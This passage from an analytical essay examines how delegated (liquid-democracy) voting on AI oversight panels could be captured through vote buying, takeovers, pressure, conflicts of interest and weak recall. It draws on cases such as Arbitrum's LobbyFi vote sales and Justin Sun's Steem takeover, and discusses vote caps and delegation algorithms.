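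In a panel of ten members with one vote each, a company must win over six people to pass a proposal that everyone opposes. In the panel's first count, where C casts five votes and G two, the company needs only C and one other person. Blocking a proposal takes five votes, because a tie defeats it. The company therefore needs five people when votes are equal, but only C after the delegations. In AI oversight, blocking may be the more common aim, since a developer facing a proposed order to halt its system only has to stop the order from passing.

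The price may fall less than the number of people, because C knows that five votes are worth more than one and can ask for more. But the risks C takes by accepting, such as losing a job or reputation, or being prosecuted, hardly depend on how many votes C holds. Approaching more people also raises the chance that someone reports it. The table assumes that each person approached does so with a probability of 30%, independently of the others.

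| | Ten equal votes | Panel's first count |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to pass a proposal | 6 | 2 |
| Chance that none of them reports it | 12% | 49% |
| People needed to block a proposal | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that none of them reports it | 17% | 70% |

### Moving a few delegations

An outsider may be able to change the result without influencing C, by persuading people who delegate to C to switch. In the first count, the proposal passes by seven votes to three. If the outsider persuades B to delegate to H instead of C, A's vote moves with B's. C and H then cast three votes each, and the proposal fails in a five-to-five tie. If ten people had voted separately and split seven to three, two of them would have had to change sides to produce that tie.

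*Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) models an outsider who redirects delegations to make a favoured candidate win. Each redirection has a cost, and the outsider has a fixed budget. In an example with six voters, redirecting one delegation raises the favoured candidate from four approvals to five and changes the winner.

If each voter has one delegate and approves one candidate, a computer can quickly find the cheapest set of changes, even for a large electorate. The problem becomes NP-hard if voters can approve several candidates or name several delegates. That difficulty offers an oversight body little protection, because a panel whose members each have one delegate and vote yes or no is the easy case, and an outsider needs only a plan that works, not the cheapest one.

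A later paper, *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025), finds a similar pattern when the outsider wants to increase one person's voting weight instead of changing a result. In its model, a system chooses who will vote from the delegates each member accepts. The outsider's calculation is easy if members accept at most one delegate each, and mostly hard if they accept more.

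Both models assume the outsider knows every delegation and what it would cost to change it, which nobody knows in practice. The 2024 paper does not estimate whether such interference could succeed in a real vote, leaving that to later work. It does establish that people in the middle of delegation chains need protection as well as the super-voters, since each of them can move other people's votes.

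### A market for delegated votes

The best-documented case of vote buying comes from Arbitrum, a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through a DAO. Curialab's *Quantifying Decentralization* reports that the ten largest addresses control nearly half of the delegated votes. Some holders delegate to LobbyFi, a marketplace that sells their votes one proposal at a time. According to Colebrander and Nave in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, one buyer can take the whole block of votes at a fixed price, or rival buyers can bid in an auction. They report that LobbyFi generally asks for 1% of the expected gain when somebody clearly stands to gain from a proposal.

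In spring 2025 the Arbitrum DAO elected three people to a committee that would oversee OpCo, its new operating company. The Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion* (2025) reports that a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes, and LobbyFi cast them all for Joseph Schiarizzi, one of the 12 candidates. LobbyFi had valued a seat at about 66 ETH in pay and bonus. Schiarizzi replied that he had not asked for the votes. He could not check whether he had received them, because the DAO kept ballots secret until voting closed. This secrecy did not prevent the sale, since the buyer only had to trust LobbyFi to cast the votes.

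The tokens behind the votes were worth about $6.5 million, and the buyer paid about 0.15% of that. A delegate on the DAO's forum traced 98% of LobbyFi's votes to a single wallet. Its owner still held the tokens, so a bad decision that lowered their price by more than 0.15% would have lost the owner more than the sale brought in, even if LobbyFi had passed on the whole payment. A delegate on an AI panel owns no such stake and would lose only position and reputation by selling votes.

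The purchase did not win Schiarizzi a seat. The final count on Arbitrum DAO's election page, *OpCo*, puts him fourth with 26.3 million votes, or 12.8% of the total. The bought votes made up about 9% of all votes cast. Without them he would have come sixth, but the third winner had 40.7 million. The purchase did change how others voted. SEEDgov, which votes on behalf of other holders, explained that it had begun "voting strategically" after the purchase and would back only three candidates, to avoid spreading its votes too thinly. It believed that most delegates were doing the same.

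Afterwards the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the DAO, said it would prefer to discourage vote buying and penalise it where there was clear evidence. Most of the delegates who replied opposed a ban, arguing that it would drive the deals into private chats, whereas in an open market everyone can at least see that a sale has happened. Several blamed holders who leave their votes idle, and suggested paying people to stake their tokens so that LobbyFi would have fewer votes to sell.

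The sale also undermined a conflict-of-interest rule that let candidates give themselves no more than a third of their own votes. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* proposed dropping the limit because candidates could send money to a new address and buy votes anonymously, which put honest candidates at a disadvantage. AGV, the DAO's gaming fund, chose a different safeguard for its 2026 council. If bought votes decide who wins a seat, all token holders must vote again on confirming the winner, whoever paid for the votes. This rule is better because nobody has to prove who bought the votes or why, but it can't catch private deals because it depends on knowing which votes were for sale.

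In a later election, the security firm blockful bought votes from LobbyFi, reportedly for 1.4 ETH, to show that outsiders could threaten Arbitrum's Security Council, a group of 12 that can change the network's software in an emergency. Blockful announced the purchase in *Governance Security* and promised to resign if elected. It lost because delegates who still had votes in reserve pushed it out of the top six. Entropy objected that blockful had risked the network's reputation to prove a danger people already knew about.

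Both purchases failed, and openness helped each time. But the defence also depended on other large delegates who disagreed with the buyer and had not yet voted. A panel of ten in which C holds half the votes has no such delegates. An attacker would also have no reason to announce a purchase the way blockful did.

### Taking over the voting stock

An outsider with enough money can acquire the voting rights themselves. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind a social network that runs on the Steem blockchain. Twenty elected "witnesses" run Steem. Users' votes for witnesses are weighted by the number of tokens they have locked up, and users can name a proxy to vote on their behalf. Shortly before the takeover, *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) found that many token holders neither voted nor named a proxy.

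*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, says Sun acquired 30% of all the tokens, though press reports put the figure nearer 20%. On 24 February the witnesses changed the software to block votes from those tokens. On 2 March three crypto exchanges, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, voted on Sun's side with more than 42 million tokens they held for customers, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Each user could vote for up to 30 witnesses, so the largest voting block could fill every seat. Steemit replaced all 20 leading witnesses and restored its own votes.

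By the next day, Huobi and Binance had denied taking bribes and withdrawn their votes, and Steemit employees including its lead blockchain developer had resigned, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Later that month, many users left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain without Sun's stake. Leaving is a drastic remedy, and the public could not use it against a captured regulator.

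Both sides on Steem used concentrated power. Before Sun replaced the 20 witnesses, they had disabled the largest owner's votes. But the decisive votes came from tokens that customers had left with an exchange for convenience, much as savers leave their votes with an index fund. Arbitrum has a similar weakness. By blockful's count, Binance holds more than 800 million ARB, about 40 times the block that LobbyFi sold.

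Low turnout makes a takeover cheaper. In September 2021, an attacker bought only 4% of Yuan Finance's tokens and used them to pass a proposal that handed over control of the project's governance, according to *SoK*.

When each member of a body has one vote, outsiders cannot gain votes by buying tokens, but whoever controls admission controls the votes. Fake accounts could swamp a public vote on AI. The Commission chooses all 60 members of the EU's scientific panel, and the Secretary-General draws up the list for the UN's panel, so governments and companies have a reason to lobby over appointments long before any vote. At a company, a founder's controlling stake, such as Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, prevents this kind of outside capture, but the other shareholders cannot take the founder's power back.

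### Pressure on people whose votes decide

Outsiders who cannot buy votes may try to frighten or persuade the few people whose votes matter most. Li and Pournaras give two examples from US elections. In 2016 members of the Electoral College, the 538 people who formally choose the president, received death threats and faced organised campaigns to change or block their votes. Two resigned instead of voting. In 2020 senior figures from the losing presidential campaign called two members of a county canvassing board, which certifies local results. Both members then tried to take back their votes to certify.

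Neither effort changed the result, but the second came closer to swaying the people who could have changed it. Donald Trump had won 306 electors in 2016 and needed 270, so 37 would have had to defect to deny him a majority. The canvassing board in Wayne County, Michigan, had four members, and two could block certification, so the callers had to persuade only two people. Both wavered, but only after they had voted to certify, which suggests that the timing protected the count more than the members' firmness did.

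An AI panel could face similar pressure, because its members' names are public and an order to halt a leading model might cost the developer billions of dollars. Access to confidential information can also make a member a target, regardless of voting weight. Anyone who wanted to influence an alert based on a company's confidential documents would start with the three members of the EU's scientific panel who had read them.

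### Money, jobs and information

In the slowest form of capture, delegates who depend on an organisation for their income, research or information may come to see questions as it does, without any demand or threat. The Arbitrum election shows how hard it is to distinguish this influence from ordinary expertise. According to DAOplomats' *OpCo*, the three winners worked for the Arbitrum Foundation, for Offchain Labs, which develops the network, and for Tally, which makes voting software for DAOs. SEEDgov pointed out that the committee would have authority over contracts with service providers, and that the Foundation was one of them. Another delegate's statement, also titled *OpCo*, opposed seating direct representatives of the Foundation and Offchain Labs because both held "an immense amount of soft power".

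There is no evidence that the winners acted improperly, and their knowledge of the network was a good reason to elect them. But when delegates concentrated their votes to defeat the purchase, they may have helped the candidates whose employers already had the most influence.

Much AI expertise is in the companies that an oversight body would oversee. Stanford University's AI Index found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. This figure doesn't measure experts' financial ties, but it suggests that most people with direct experience of building such models work for AI companies or used to. Researchers outside the companies may rely on them for grants, computing power, access to models or a future job.

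An expert's overall record can hide a modest but harmful bias. Suppose a specialist sides with the developer in 30% of cases whatever the evidence, and otherwise judges systems correctly 80% of the time. The specialist would be right about 56% of dangerous systems (0.7 × 0.8) and 86% of safe ones, where siding with the developer is correct. If half of all systems are dangerous, the specialist's average is 71%, which is better than that of a colleague who is right 65% of the time on both kinds. A delegator who compares only averages would therefore choose the specialist, who is worse at judging dangerous systems, where accuracy matters most.

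If all three specialists on the panel of nine have this bias and the other six members delegate to them, the panel recognises a dangerous system 59% of the time, compared with 77% with nine equal votes. These figures assume the specialists err independently. If they all worked for the same company, they would more often be wrong together.

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent this. Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of AI providers, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The UN panel's terms of reference rely more on disclosure. Members must declare financial, professional and personal conflicts, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Declarations can reveal past grants and current shareholdings, but not a job that a member hopes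 to get next year.

Neither set of rules covers delegated votes, which can give a minority with conflicts of interest a majority of the votes. On a panel of 60, for example, 12 members might have ties to AI companies and also be the best known for their technical knowledge. If two other members delegate to each of them, those 12 cast 36 votes, five more than the 31 needed for a majority. The EU's ban on delegating responsibilities prevents this on its own panel, though it may also reduce the expertise behind the panel's votes.

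When votes can be delegated, requiring conflicted members to step aside can block a proposal. If C withdraws from the first count because of a conflict and nobody else changes anything, the proposal fails, just as it does when C stays away. A company facing a restriction could therefore gain from having C disqualified. Such a rule would be safe only if the votes delegated by A, B, D and E first returned to them or went to a replacement they had chosen.

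### Whether many small voters are harder to sway

Defenders of delegation can reply that large groups of small voters can be corrupted too. A single vote among thousands is unlikely to change the result, so a voter who sells it gives up very little. In 2021 somebody tried to take over Venus, a crypto lending service, with a proposal that promised its supporters tokens worth $29 million, according to *SoK*. Small voters may also follow a crowd. Li and Pournaras cite randomised experiments in which showing people that something was already popular led more of them to endorse it.

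In money alone, buying a majority may cost about the same whether people cast their own votes or delegate them. If 100,000 people have one vote each and would sell it for $20, a majority costs about $1 million. If ten delegates instead hold 10,000 votes each, a buyer with the same $1 million could offer six of them about $167,000 each, which might or might not be enough.

A deal is much harder to keep secret with many small voters than with a few delegates. If only one in 10,000 small voters would report an offer, the chance that none of the 50,001 reports it is below 1%. If six delegates would each report it with a probability of 30%, the chance that none does is 12%. Anyone buying thousands of votes has to make the offer more or less in public, as the Venus proposal did, which gives opponents time to organise. Threatening thousands of voters is also harder, because contacting them all individually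 takes too long.

The case for delegation is strongest when outsiders rely on persuasion. A company can legally advertise to the public, and people who have never read a safety report have little basis for judging its claims. A delegate who has studied the evidence is harder to mislead. In a public vote on AI, delegation could therefore reduce the influence of advertising while increasing the danger of bribes and threats, though that danger shrinks as the votes spread over more delegates. On a panel of experts, advertising is a minor worry because every member can read the evidence, so a delegate who holds many votes makes bribery and pressure easier and offers little protection in return.

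## How delegates can be held to account

The usual answer to the danger of capture is that delegators will take their votes back from delegates who sell or misuse them. This requires delegators to see what a delegate did, judge whether it was right, and withdraw their votes in time to make a difference. Parties and DAOs have had trouble with all three. Making votes more visible to delegators also helps vote buyers check how a delegate voted.

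### How often delegators withdraw their votes

In theory, recall separates liquid democracy from electing a parliament. Instant recall is meant to stop a political elite from forming, according to *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?* (Deseriis, 2022), which is based on interviews with Pirate Party members and LiquidFeedback's developers.

The best-documented recall involves Martin Haase, the linguistics professor whose vote *Der Spiegel* likened to a decree. He held about 150 delegations when only 673 of the system's 3,600 registered members had ever delegated to anyone. In 2010 many members expected him to support an unconditional basic income. He instead passed his votes to another member, who voted against the motion, and it failed. About 50 members then withdrew their delegations, according to the magazine's account, which appears in *Characterizing Properties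 and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy* (Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer, 2022). Haase later approved a revised motion, and his support grew again.

The recall of delegations clearly restrained Haase, but only after the motion had failed, and it took a prominent issue and a surprising vote. Haase told Deseriis of at least two occasions when unpopular decisions cost him many delegations. Over the same period, power became more concentrated because fewer members voted directly. The top five delegates cast about a third of the votes in 2010, and the leading delegates cast up to half in 2011.

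Delegated voting systems are often designed so that recalling a delegate comes too late to change the current vote. Arbitrum records each delegate's voting power when voting opens, so a holder who withdraws support after seeing how a delegate voted can affect only later decisions. On Cardano, another blockchain with elected delegates, holders can switch delegates for free and without locking up their tokens, but the change takes effect only in the next five-day period. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) argues that easy switching keeps delegates continuously accountable and prevents them from becoming entrenched. So far, easy switching has not spread power widely. *Lessons in Decentralized Governance*, a post on Cardano's forum, reports that about 11 delegates control slightly more than half of the active votes, and that some of them benefit from being the default choice in wallet software.

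Large holders use recall more decisively. According to the same post, the investment firm a16z withdrew more than 20 million UNI from nine delegates, most of them university groups, in June 2025. That is half of the 40 million votes a Uniswap proposal needs. A delegate with one big backer therefore has a strong reason to please that backer, while a delegate with thousands of small backers may hardly notice when a few leave.

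Delegates can also lose votes gradually. Arbitrum's *RAD Update #2* (2026) looked at 33 delegates who had taken part in an earlier pay scheme but not in its successor. Most had fallen well below the old scheme's minimum of 50,000 votes, and many had almost none left. Holders may have abandoned inactive delegates or sold their tokens, and the figures do not distinguish between the two.

Small delegators seldom act because checking a delegate takes nearly as long as voting. The median delegate in the Pirate Party voted on 64 issues, so a delegator who spent ten minutes checking each vote would need almost 11 hours. Sharing the work makes broken promises much easier to find. If a delegate breaks a promise in one of 50 votes, a delegator who checks five votes at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 delegators do the same and share what they find, the chance rises to 88%. One attentive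 person can also be enough. Pahari and colleagues describe how a prominent member of Indexed Finance, a DAO, warned the others about a proposal that would have drained its treasury, and many of them voted against it at the last minute.

### Absent and anonymous delegates

Absence should be the easiest failure to judge, since judging it requires no knowledge of the subject. Yet delegates in DAOs vote on only about a third of proposals, and many keep their delegations anyway. Even among delegates who had signed up for Arbitrum's pay scheme, three did not vote once between June and August 2026 (Arbitrum, 2026).

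Anonymity makes delegates harder to judge. A blockchain shows every vote an address has cast, but not who owns the address, who employs the owner or whether the owner also runs other addresses. The delegates on Arbitrum's payment list for August include companies, student clubs and people who go by handles such as cp0x. A delegator can see that a pseudonymous delegate voted for a grant, but not whether that delegate would receive some of the money.

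Arbitrum partly solves this by making delegates pass identity and compliance checks with its operating company before they receive any pay. A private check can catch a person who enrols twice, but it does not help delegators spot a conflict of interest. An oversight body that allowed anonymous delegates would need at least a public declaration of interests alongside the private check. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) notes that conflict disclosure, published reasons and easy switching make delegates easier to challenge, but that none prevents concentration.

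### What happens when delegates are paid

Delegates do unpaid work, so paying them is an obvious way to improve attendance. Since November 2025, Arbitrum has set aside a budget for each proposal and divided it among delegates who vote, in proportion to their voting power and up to a cap. Arbitrum's *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* required delegates to have at least 200,000 votes, take part in 75% of the month's proposals and publish their reasons within five days. It excluded AI agents and services that sell votes.

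Enrolled delegates vote far more often than the average DAO delegate. They took part in 80% of possible votes in November 2025, 91% in December, 67% in July 2026 and 81% in August. But most of them had been in the earlier scheme, and nobody measured how often they would have voted without pay. The company Entropy voted against the scheme because it doubted that paying for votes was worthwhile.

The scheme's main aim was to increase the total number of votes cast. Arbitrum counted 186 million votes from enrolled delegates on a constitutional proposal in December. They cast 156 million, or 16% fewer, on one that closed in August. Two votes are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show the steady growth that the scheme was supposed to produce. The number of delegates who received money rose from 21 in July to 27 in August, mainly because August had fewer proposals, which lowered the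 required attendance from 75% to 50%.

The scheme required delegates to publish reasons for their votes, to show that they had thought about them. Before it started, one delegate warned that people would post AI-written filler to collect the reward. By March 2026, the operating company admitted in Arbitrum's *RAD Update #3* (2026) that nobody checked the quality of the reasons, so a delegate could qualify by writing that they liked the proposal. The company called the requirement "a pointless matter of bureaucracy", and failing to meet it was the most common reason delegates lost pay.

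New rules in May cut the penalty for failing to give timely reasons from the whole reward for that vote to 10% of it. The share of votes with timely reasons fell from 68% in April to 49% in May, but was 67% in June, 60% in July and 62% in August, so the size of the penalty cannot be the only influence. In August, seven delegates voted on everything without explaining any of their votes. Those entitled to the maximum reward of $1,500 lost only $150 as a result.

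Some of the rules also reward the wrong things. Because pay depends on voting power, one delegate received $1,500 in August and another $67 for voting on the same three proposals. The operating company consulted the delegates before it relaxed the rules, and most who replied were in favour. One delegate disclosed that the changes affected its own pay. Another objected that even a weak requirement encourages people to read a proposal before they vote.

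It is less clear whether the new scheme costs more. *RAD Update #3* put its rewards at $54,000 a month for 2.5 proposals, compared with $67,000 for 5.6 under the old scheme, and *Lessons in Decentralized Governance* uses these figures as a warning. But the monthly accounts in Arbitrum's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026) add up to $144,500 for 16 proposals over seven months, so the $54,000 was probably a total for several months. The accounts put the cost at about $9,000 per proposal, compared with $12,000 under the old scheme.

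Uniswap ran a more generous scheme from June 2024 to February 2026. It paid delegates up to $6,000 a month, half for voting on at least 80% of proposals and half for publishing their reasons on time and attending calls. All 12 delegates in the first round voted on everything, but overall turnout still fell. Votes for an average proposal dropped from about 72 million in 2021 to 45 million in 2025 (converted from the post's figures on how far proposals exceeded the 40 million threshold). The payments did not cause this fall, since most of it came before they began and a16z's withdrawal contributed later, but they did not reverse it. In December 2025, a proposal to use fees to benefit token holders drew 125 million votes. The post concludes that a stake in the result brings out more voters than pay does, though it was written to win funding for a different kind of incentive.

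Another option is to pay delegators as well as delegates. ENS started a three-month pilot in July 2026 that rewards active delegates and the people who delegate to them, with 90% of the money going to the delegators. This gives token holders a reason to leave a delegate who stops voting, but no extra reason to leave one who votes badly. One ENS delegate worried that people would delegate, collect the money and ignore everything else.

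These schemes suggest that payment can get people who are already active to attend, but that written reasons are worth little unless somebody reads them. An oversight body with a few dozen delegates could afford to have an independent reviewer read a random sample of the reasons. Arbitrum graded delegates' contributions under its earlier scheme, and one delegate complained that the results took three weeks and that administration cost too much.

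### Who should see the votes

Delegators cannot hold a delegate to account for a secret vote. But if everyone can see the vote, a vote buyer can check it before paying, and an employer can punish the wrong choice. The Pirate Party never resolved this conflict. Its voting software, LiquidFeedback, showed every vote and delegation to all users so that they could verify the count. Many members feared that this would create a database of their political opinions, which party leaders or the state could search.

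As a compromise, members could take part under an alias that was not linked to the party's register. This protected them from outsiders but weakened accountability, because members who delegated to an alias might not know whom they were trusting. Marina Weisband, the party's political director in 2011 and 2012, later told Deseriis that politicians should be open about their decisions and private citizens deserve protection, but in liquid democracy the same person is both.

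Members of parliament usually vote on laws in public, so that citizens can check their records, and choose speakers and committee chairs in secret, which protects them from threats and bribes. By analogy, an AI safety institution would publish delegates' votes on issues but keep members' choices of delegate secret, because choosing a delegate resembles an election. LiquidFeedback made no such distinction, and its developers advised against using it for elections.

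*Melting democracy* (Ngo, 2020) proposes that only people with more than a certain number of delegated votes should have to act in public. In the Pirate Party, a threshold of 100 delegations would have applied to the 38 most powerful of nearly 14,000 users, and everyone else would have kept their privacy. But someone with 99 delegations would not be accountable to anyone, and a vote buyer could spread purchases among several such people.

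In a comment on the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggests giving each person a private vote and a public one. The private vote either counts directly or goes to a delegate. The public vote determines only how the votes delegated to that person are cast. Delegators can then see how their votes were used, while the delegate's own vote stays private. Ngo objects that he would want to cast both votes the same way, so the public one would reveal the private one. This loss of privacy is a real drawback for someone with two delegations, but a small one for someone with thousands.

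Kosoy also mentions letting only a delegate's own delegators see the public vote, which resembles Google's Golden Rule. A determined vote buyer could still see it by delegating a single vote to that delegate.

Another option is to delay disclosure. In Li and Pournaras's system, nobody can read who delegated to whom while voting is open, and everything becomes public afterwards. Someone under pressure can submit the ballot they were told to cast and then replace it, and nobody can tell until the count that the replacement differs. But a vote buyer who waits until after the count can still check how the person voted.

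I would put accountability first for delegates, because without it the people whose votes they cast have no protection. This reasoning does not apply to members who cast only their own votes.

### When an algorithm assigns the delegates

Some designs ask members for several acceptable delegates and let a central algorithm choose among them, usually to spread votes more evenly. Brubach and colleagues show that this can make delegates harder to hold to account, because members may no longer understand where their votes went or what would happen if they switched delegates.

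A member has the right to delegate if the system passes on their vote whenever some chain of acceptable delegates leads to a person who votes. Brubach and colleagues prove that no system can guarantee this right while capping the number of votes a delegate may hold below the size of the group. In a group of two with a cap of one vote, for example, neither member can delegate to the other.

Suppose member A lists B and C as acceptable delegates without ranking them. B votes yes, C votes no, and the result depends on A's vote. An algorithm that must delegate A's vote along a single route has to pick one, and A's preferences give it no basis for doing so. A proof generalises this example, showing that when members don't rank their delegates, no deterministic algorithm can respect the right to delegate, give every member a single route for their vote and avoid deciding some results arbitrarily.

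Ranked lists can also send a delegate's own vote and the votes they receive to different people. Suppose A's first choice is B, B's is C and C's is A, and each has a second choice who votes. If the system must send each person's own vote to their first choice, A's vote goes to B. To stop it from circling forever, either B or C has to send it to their second choice, but that person's own vote still goes to their first choice. People who delegated to that person therefore cannot find out what happened to their votes just by asking how that person's own vote was used.

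Surprisingly, withdrawing support from one side can help it. Gölz and colleagues proposed an algorithm that makes the largest voting weight as small as possible. Suppose that in a group of seven, Yara votes yes, and Nils and Noor vote no. Noor has one delegator, and so does Ada, who delegates to Yara. Max will accept either Yara or Noor. The algorithm gives Max's vote to Noor so that nobody has more than three votes, and the proposal fails by four to three.

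Ada then decides that "no" was right. She sees that Max's vote went to "no", so she delegates to him in the next vote. Max now brings three votes: his own, Ada's and her delegator's. These would bring Noor's total to five but Yara's only to four, so the algorithm sends them to Yara. Yara votes "yes", so Ada's attempt to oppose the proposal causes it to pass by four to three.

| System | Limits concentration | Guarantees the right to delegate | Gives every vote a member holds a single route | Switching delegates has a predictable effect |
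|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiquidFeedback, one delegate each | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Votes, ranked delegates | No | Yes | Only for the member's own vote | Unclear |
| Kahng and colleagues' cap | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gölz and colleagues' smallest maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A small panel can avoid these surprises by showing members a proposed assignment and letting them object before the vote. In a public vote with millions of delegations, almost nobody would check their assignment, so a simple rule that people can follow is worth some extra concentration of voting power.

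### Own judgement or the delegators' views

Delegators also need to know what standard to judge a delegate by. Some may want a delegate to study the question and decide, while others may want one who will vote as they would have. Germany's constitution takes the first view of members of parliament, making them responsible only to their conscience.

Li and Pournaras compare the two roles using the survey respondents from Aarau's vote on local projects. They measure how closely each outcome agrees with the result when all 222 respondents vote, as the share of project pairs in which the same project comes out ahead. Agreement is 84.7% if the less expert half doesn't vote. It falls to 82.5% if that half delegates and the delegates vote their own preferences, but rises to 90.8% if each delegate casts the average ballot of the people they represent.

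The delegates were older than the people they represented and cared about different projects. A free clothes exchange and a boule project drew 64% of their points from the less expert half. When delegates followed their own preferences, the clothes exchange failed to win funding in 98% of the simulated runs and the boule project in 90%. With average ballots, both won funding in every run.

These results depend on how the town counts votes. Under a simpler rule that funds projects in order of total points, personal ballots lowered agreement by 10%. Across 20 other city votes, personal ballots typically made no difference, and ballots based on the median view of each delegate's group lowered agreement by about 5% under the rule Aarau uses. The comparison also favours delegates who copy their supporters, because the benchmark is what everyone already wanted. If a delegate represents five people,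 five copies of the group's average ballot give each project the same total points as the five separate ballots. The delegate adds no knowledge, and somebody has to collect everyone's views first. In Li and Pournaras's system, delegates cannot collect them, because they don't know who their delegators are until voting ends.

A delegate who follows their delegators' views on factual questions can waste their own expertise. In the panel of ten, C is right 80% of the time and the four people who delegate to C are each right 60% of the time. If C voted with the majority of the five, C's ballot would be right only 75% of the time.

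Delegates should therefore say in advance which role they are taking. When a vote concerns the safety of a particular model, the delegate should use their own judgement and explain it. When it concerns how much risk the public should bear, the delegate should find out what their delegators think, and delegators can then compare the delegate's vote with their own views.

### Confidential evidence and late harm

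Oversight of AI makes each of the three steps harder. The public cannot see a company's secret test results, and most members of the EU's scientific panel could not see them either. A delegate could publish a vote and a vague reason while the evidence that would expose a bad decision stays secret.

A practical way to hold delegates to account while protecting secrets is to have them write down their full reasons and a numerical forecast of the danger when they vote. The body would publish the vote and a redacted version of this record, and could release the rest once the secrets had lost their commercial or security value. A reviewer with access to the evidence would read a sample of the full reasons. Delegators would still have to trust the reviewer, who would be independent of the delegate and the company and hold no delegated votes to sell.

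Harm may also appear too late for recall to matter. If a delegate approves a system in 2027, people may not discover the damage until 2031. The term of an expert appointed to the EU's panel in June 2026 ends in 2028. Fear of losing delegations cannot restrain someone who will have left before the harm is discovered, so delegators have to judge what they can observe sooner, such as attendance, declared interests and how well the delegate predicts the results of later tests.

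Recall works best before a decision becomes final. A body could ask delegates to tell their delegators how they intend to vote two days before voting closes, so that those who disagree can vote directly. The company would also learn whom to lobby, so a panel might restrict the announcement to its members. If Haase had given such notice, the 50 members who left him could have supported the basic income motion themselves. If a dangerous system must be halted too quickly for notice, delegates could impose a temporary halt, and members could vote directly within a few weeks on whether to keep it.

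## Rules that limit concentrated voting power

Recall depends on delegators monitoring their delegates, and many do very little monitoring. An organisation can also set rules that limit a delegate's power whether or not anyone is watching. In the first count of the panel of ten, C (five votes) and G (two) pass the proposal against H, I and J (one each). Most of the rules below change this count, and some reverse the result.

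### A cap on each delegate's votes

The most direct rule caps the number of votes one person can hold. If voters delegate on their own, no rule can both improve some decisions and guarantee no harm on every network. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng and colleagues design a capped procedure called GreedyCap that does both. It needs a central operator who knows which people each voter trusts as clearly better informed. The operator finds the person trusted by the most voters in the pool and gives that person delegations up to the cap. The delegate and those voters then leave the pool, and the operator repeats the step until the pool is empty. Voters left over because of the cap delegate to someone else they trust or vote themselves. Delegates cannot pass on the votes they receive.

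Suppose A, B, D and E all trust C, F trusts G, and no one may cast more than three votes. C receives two delegations, say from A and B, G receives F's, and D and E have to cast their own votes. C and G cast five votes for the proposal and H, I and J cast three against, so it passes unless D and E both reject it. The cap reduces C's share of the voting power, measured by the Banzhaf index, from 79% to 35%.

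GreedyCap does no harm in large groups if the cap keeps rising with the group's size, but more slowly than the square root of its logarithm, and everyone's competence stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The proof treats clear and close votes separately. If direct voting would clearly give the wrong answer, delegation can do no harm. If it would clearly give the right one, delegation under a small cap adds too little randomness to overturn it. In a close vote, if many people delegate, the gain in average competence outweighs the extra randomness, and if few do, almost nothing changes.

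Depending on how competent the voters are, delegation can make the correct option less likely to win even when nobody has more than two votes. For example, suppose that of 1,001 voters, 500 are always right, 499 are always wrong, and the last two are right with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. If everyone votes directly, the correct option wins when at least one of the last two is right, which happens 78% of the time. If the less accurate of the two delegates to the other, the correct option wins only 67% of the time.

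The condition on the cap is strict, since the square root of the natural logarithm of the group's size is about 3 for a group of 10,000 and below 5 for everyone on Earth. The theorem concerns how the cap grows and does not set a number for a particular group. But it does not support a cap of 5% of all votes, which would be 500 votes in a group of 10,000. A looser cap can still work when the correct side has a comfortable lead, as in the earlier example of a hundred delegates with 100 votes each.

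For a small body, simpler arithmetic is more useful:

people needed to win ≥ votes needed to win ÷ cap.

On a 60-member panel where a decision needs 31 votes, one member with 30 delegations could decide alone. If each member can cast at most three votes, at least 11 members must agree.

The main weakness of caps is that voters can evade them. D and E can ask how C will vote and mark their own ballots the same way, which restores the seven-to-three result. Gölz and colleagues object to caps because this copying hides the super-voter's influence without reducing it. In a public vote, a popular delegate could also send surplus supporters to allies, so a 10% cap would only split a 30% bloc among three delegates.

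A cap still helps, because each ally can break the agreement and an outsider has to win over three people instead of one. A body can also count delegates who share an employer or a funder as one person, though it cannot detect a private deal.

### One vote for a colleague

The EU has long had a very low cap on delegated votes in its Council, where national ministers vote on EU laws. Under Article 239 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Council member may act for at most one other member. A minister who has to leave early can ask a colleague to vote for them, and the colleague then casts two votes. A minister who holds a colleague's vote cannot pass it on together with their own, because the recipient would then have three. Delegated votes can therefore never outnumber the votes that ministers cast for themselves.

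The rule limits how many votes a minister can cast, but not how much of the EU's population those votes represent. Most Council decisions need the support of 15 of the 27 states, which must also represent 65% of the EU's population. A minister who acted for both Germany and France would represent about a third of that population. The EU AI Board would not have this problem, since each state has one vote. If the Board adopted the same limit, at least seven representatives would have to agree to reach the 14 votes needed to adopt a document. The rule has lasted a long time, which suggests that governments find it workable. It is unclear how much concentration the rule prevents, because there is no Council without it for comparison.

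Suppose a cap lets C keep only one delegation on the panel of ten, say B's. If A, D and E find no other delegate, their votes drop out and the proposal passes by four to three. If they delegate to H, I and J instead, all ten votes count and the proposal fails by four to six. A body that sets a cap therefore also has to decide what happens to the votes above it. The safest rule is to tell the affected members before the vote and let them choose again.

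### Several acceptable delegates

Gölz and colleagues prefer a voluntary method, their own algorithm, which chooses among the delegates each member finds acceptable, keeping the largest voting weight as small as possible. The algorithm must first get as many votes as possible to a ballot, so it can't reduce anyone's weight by discarding votes.

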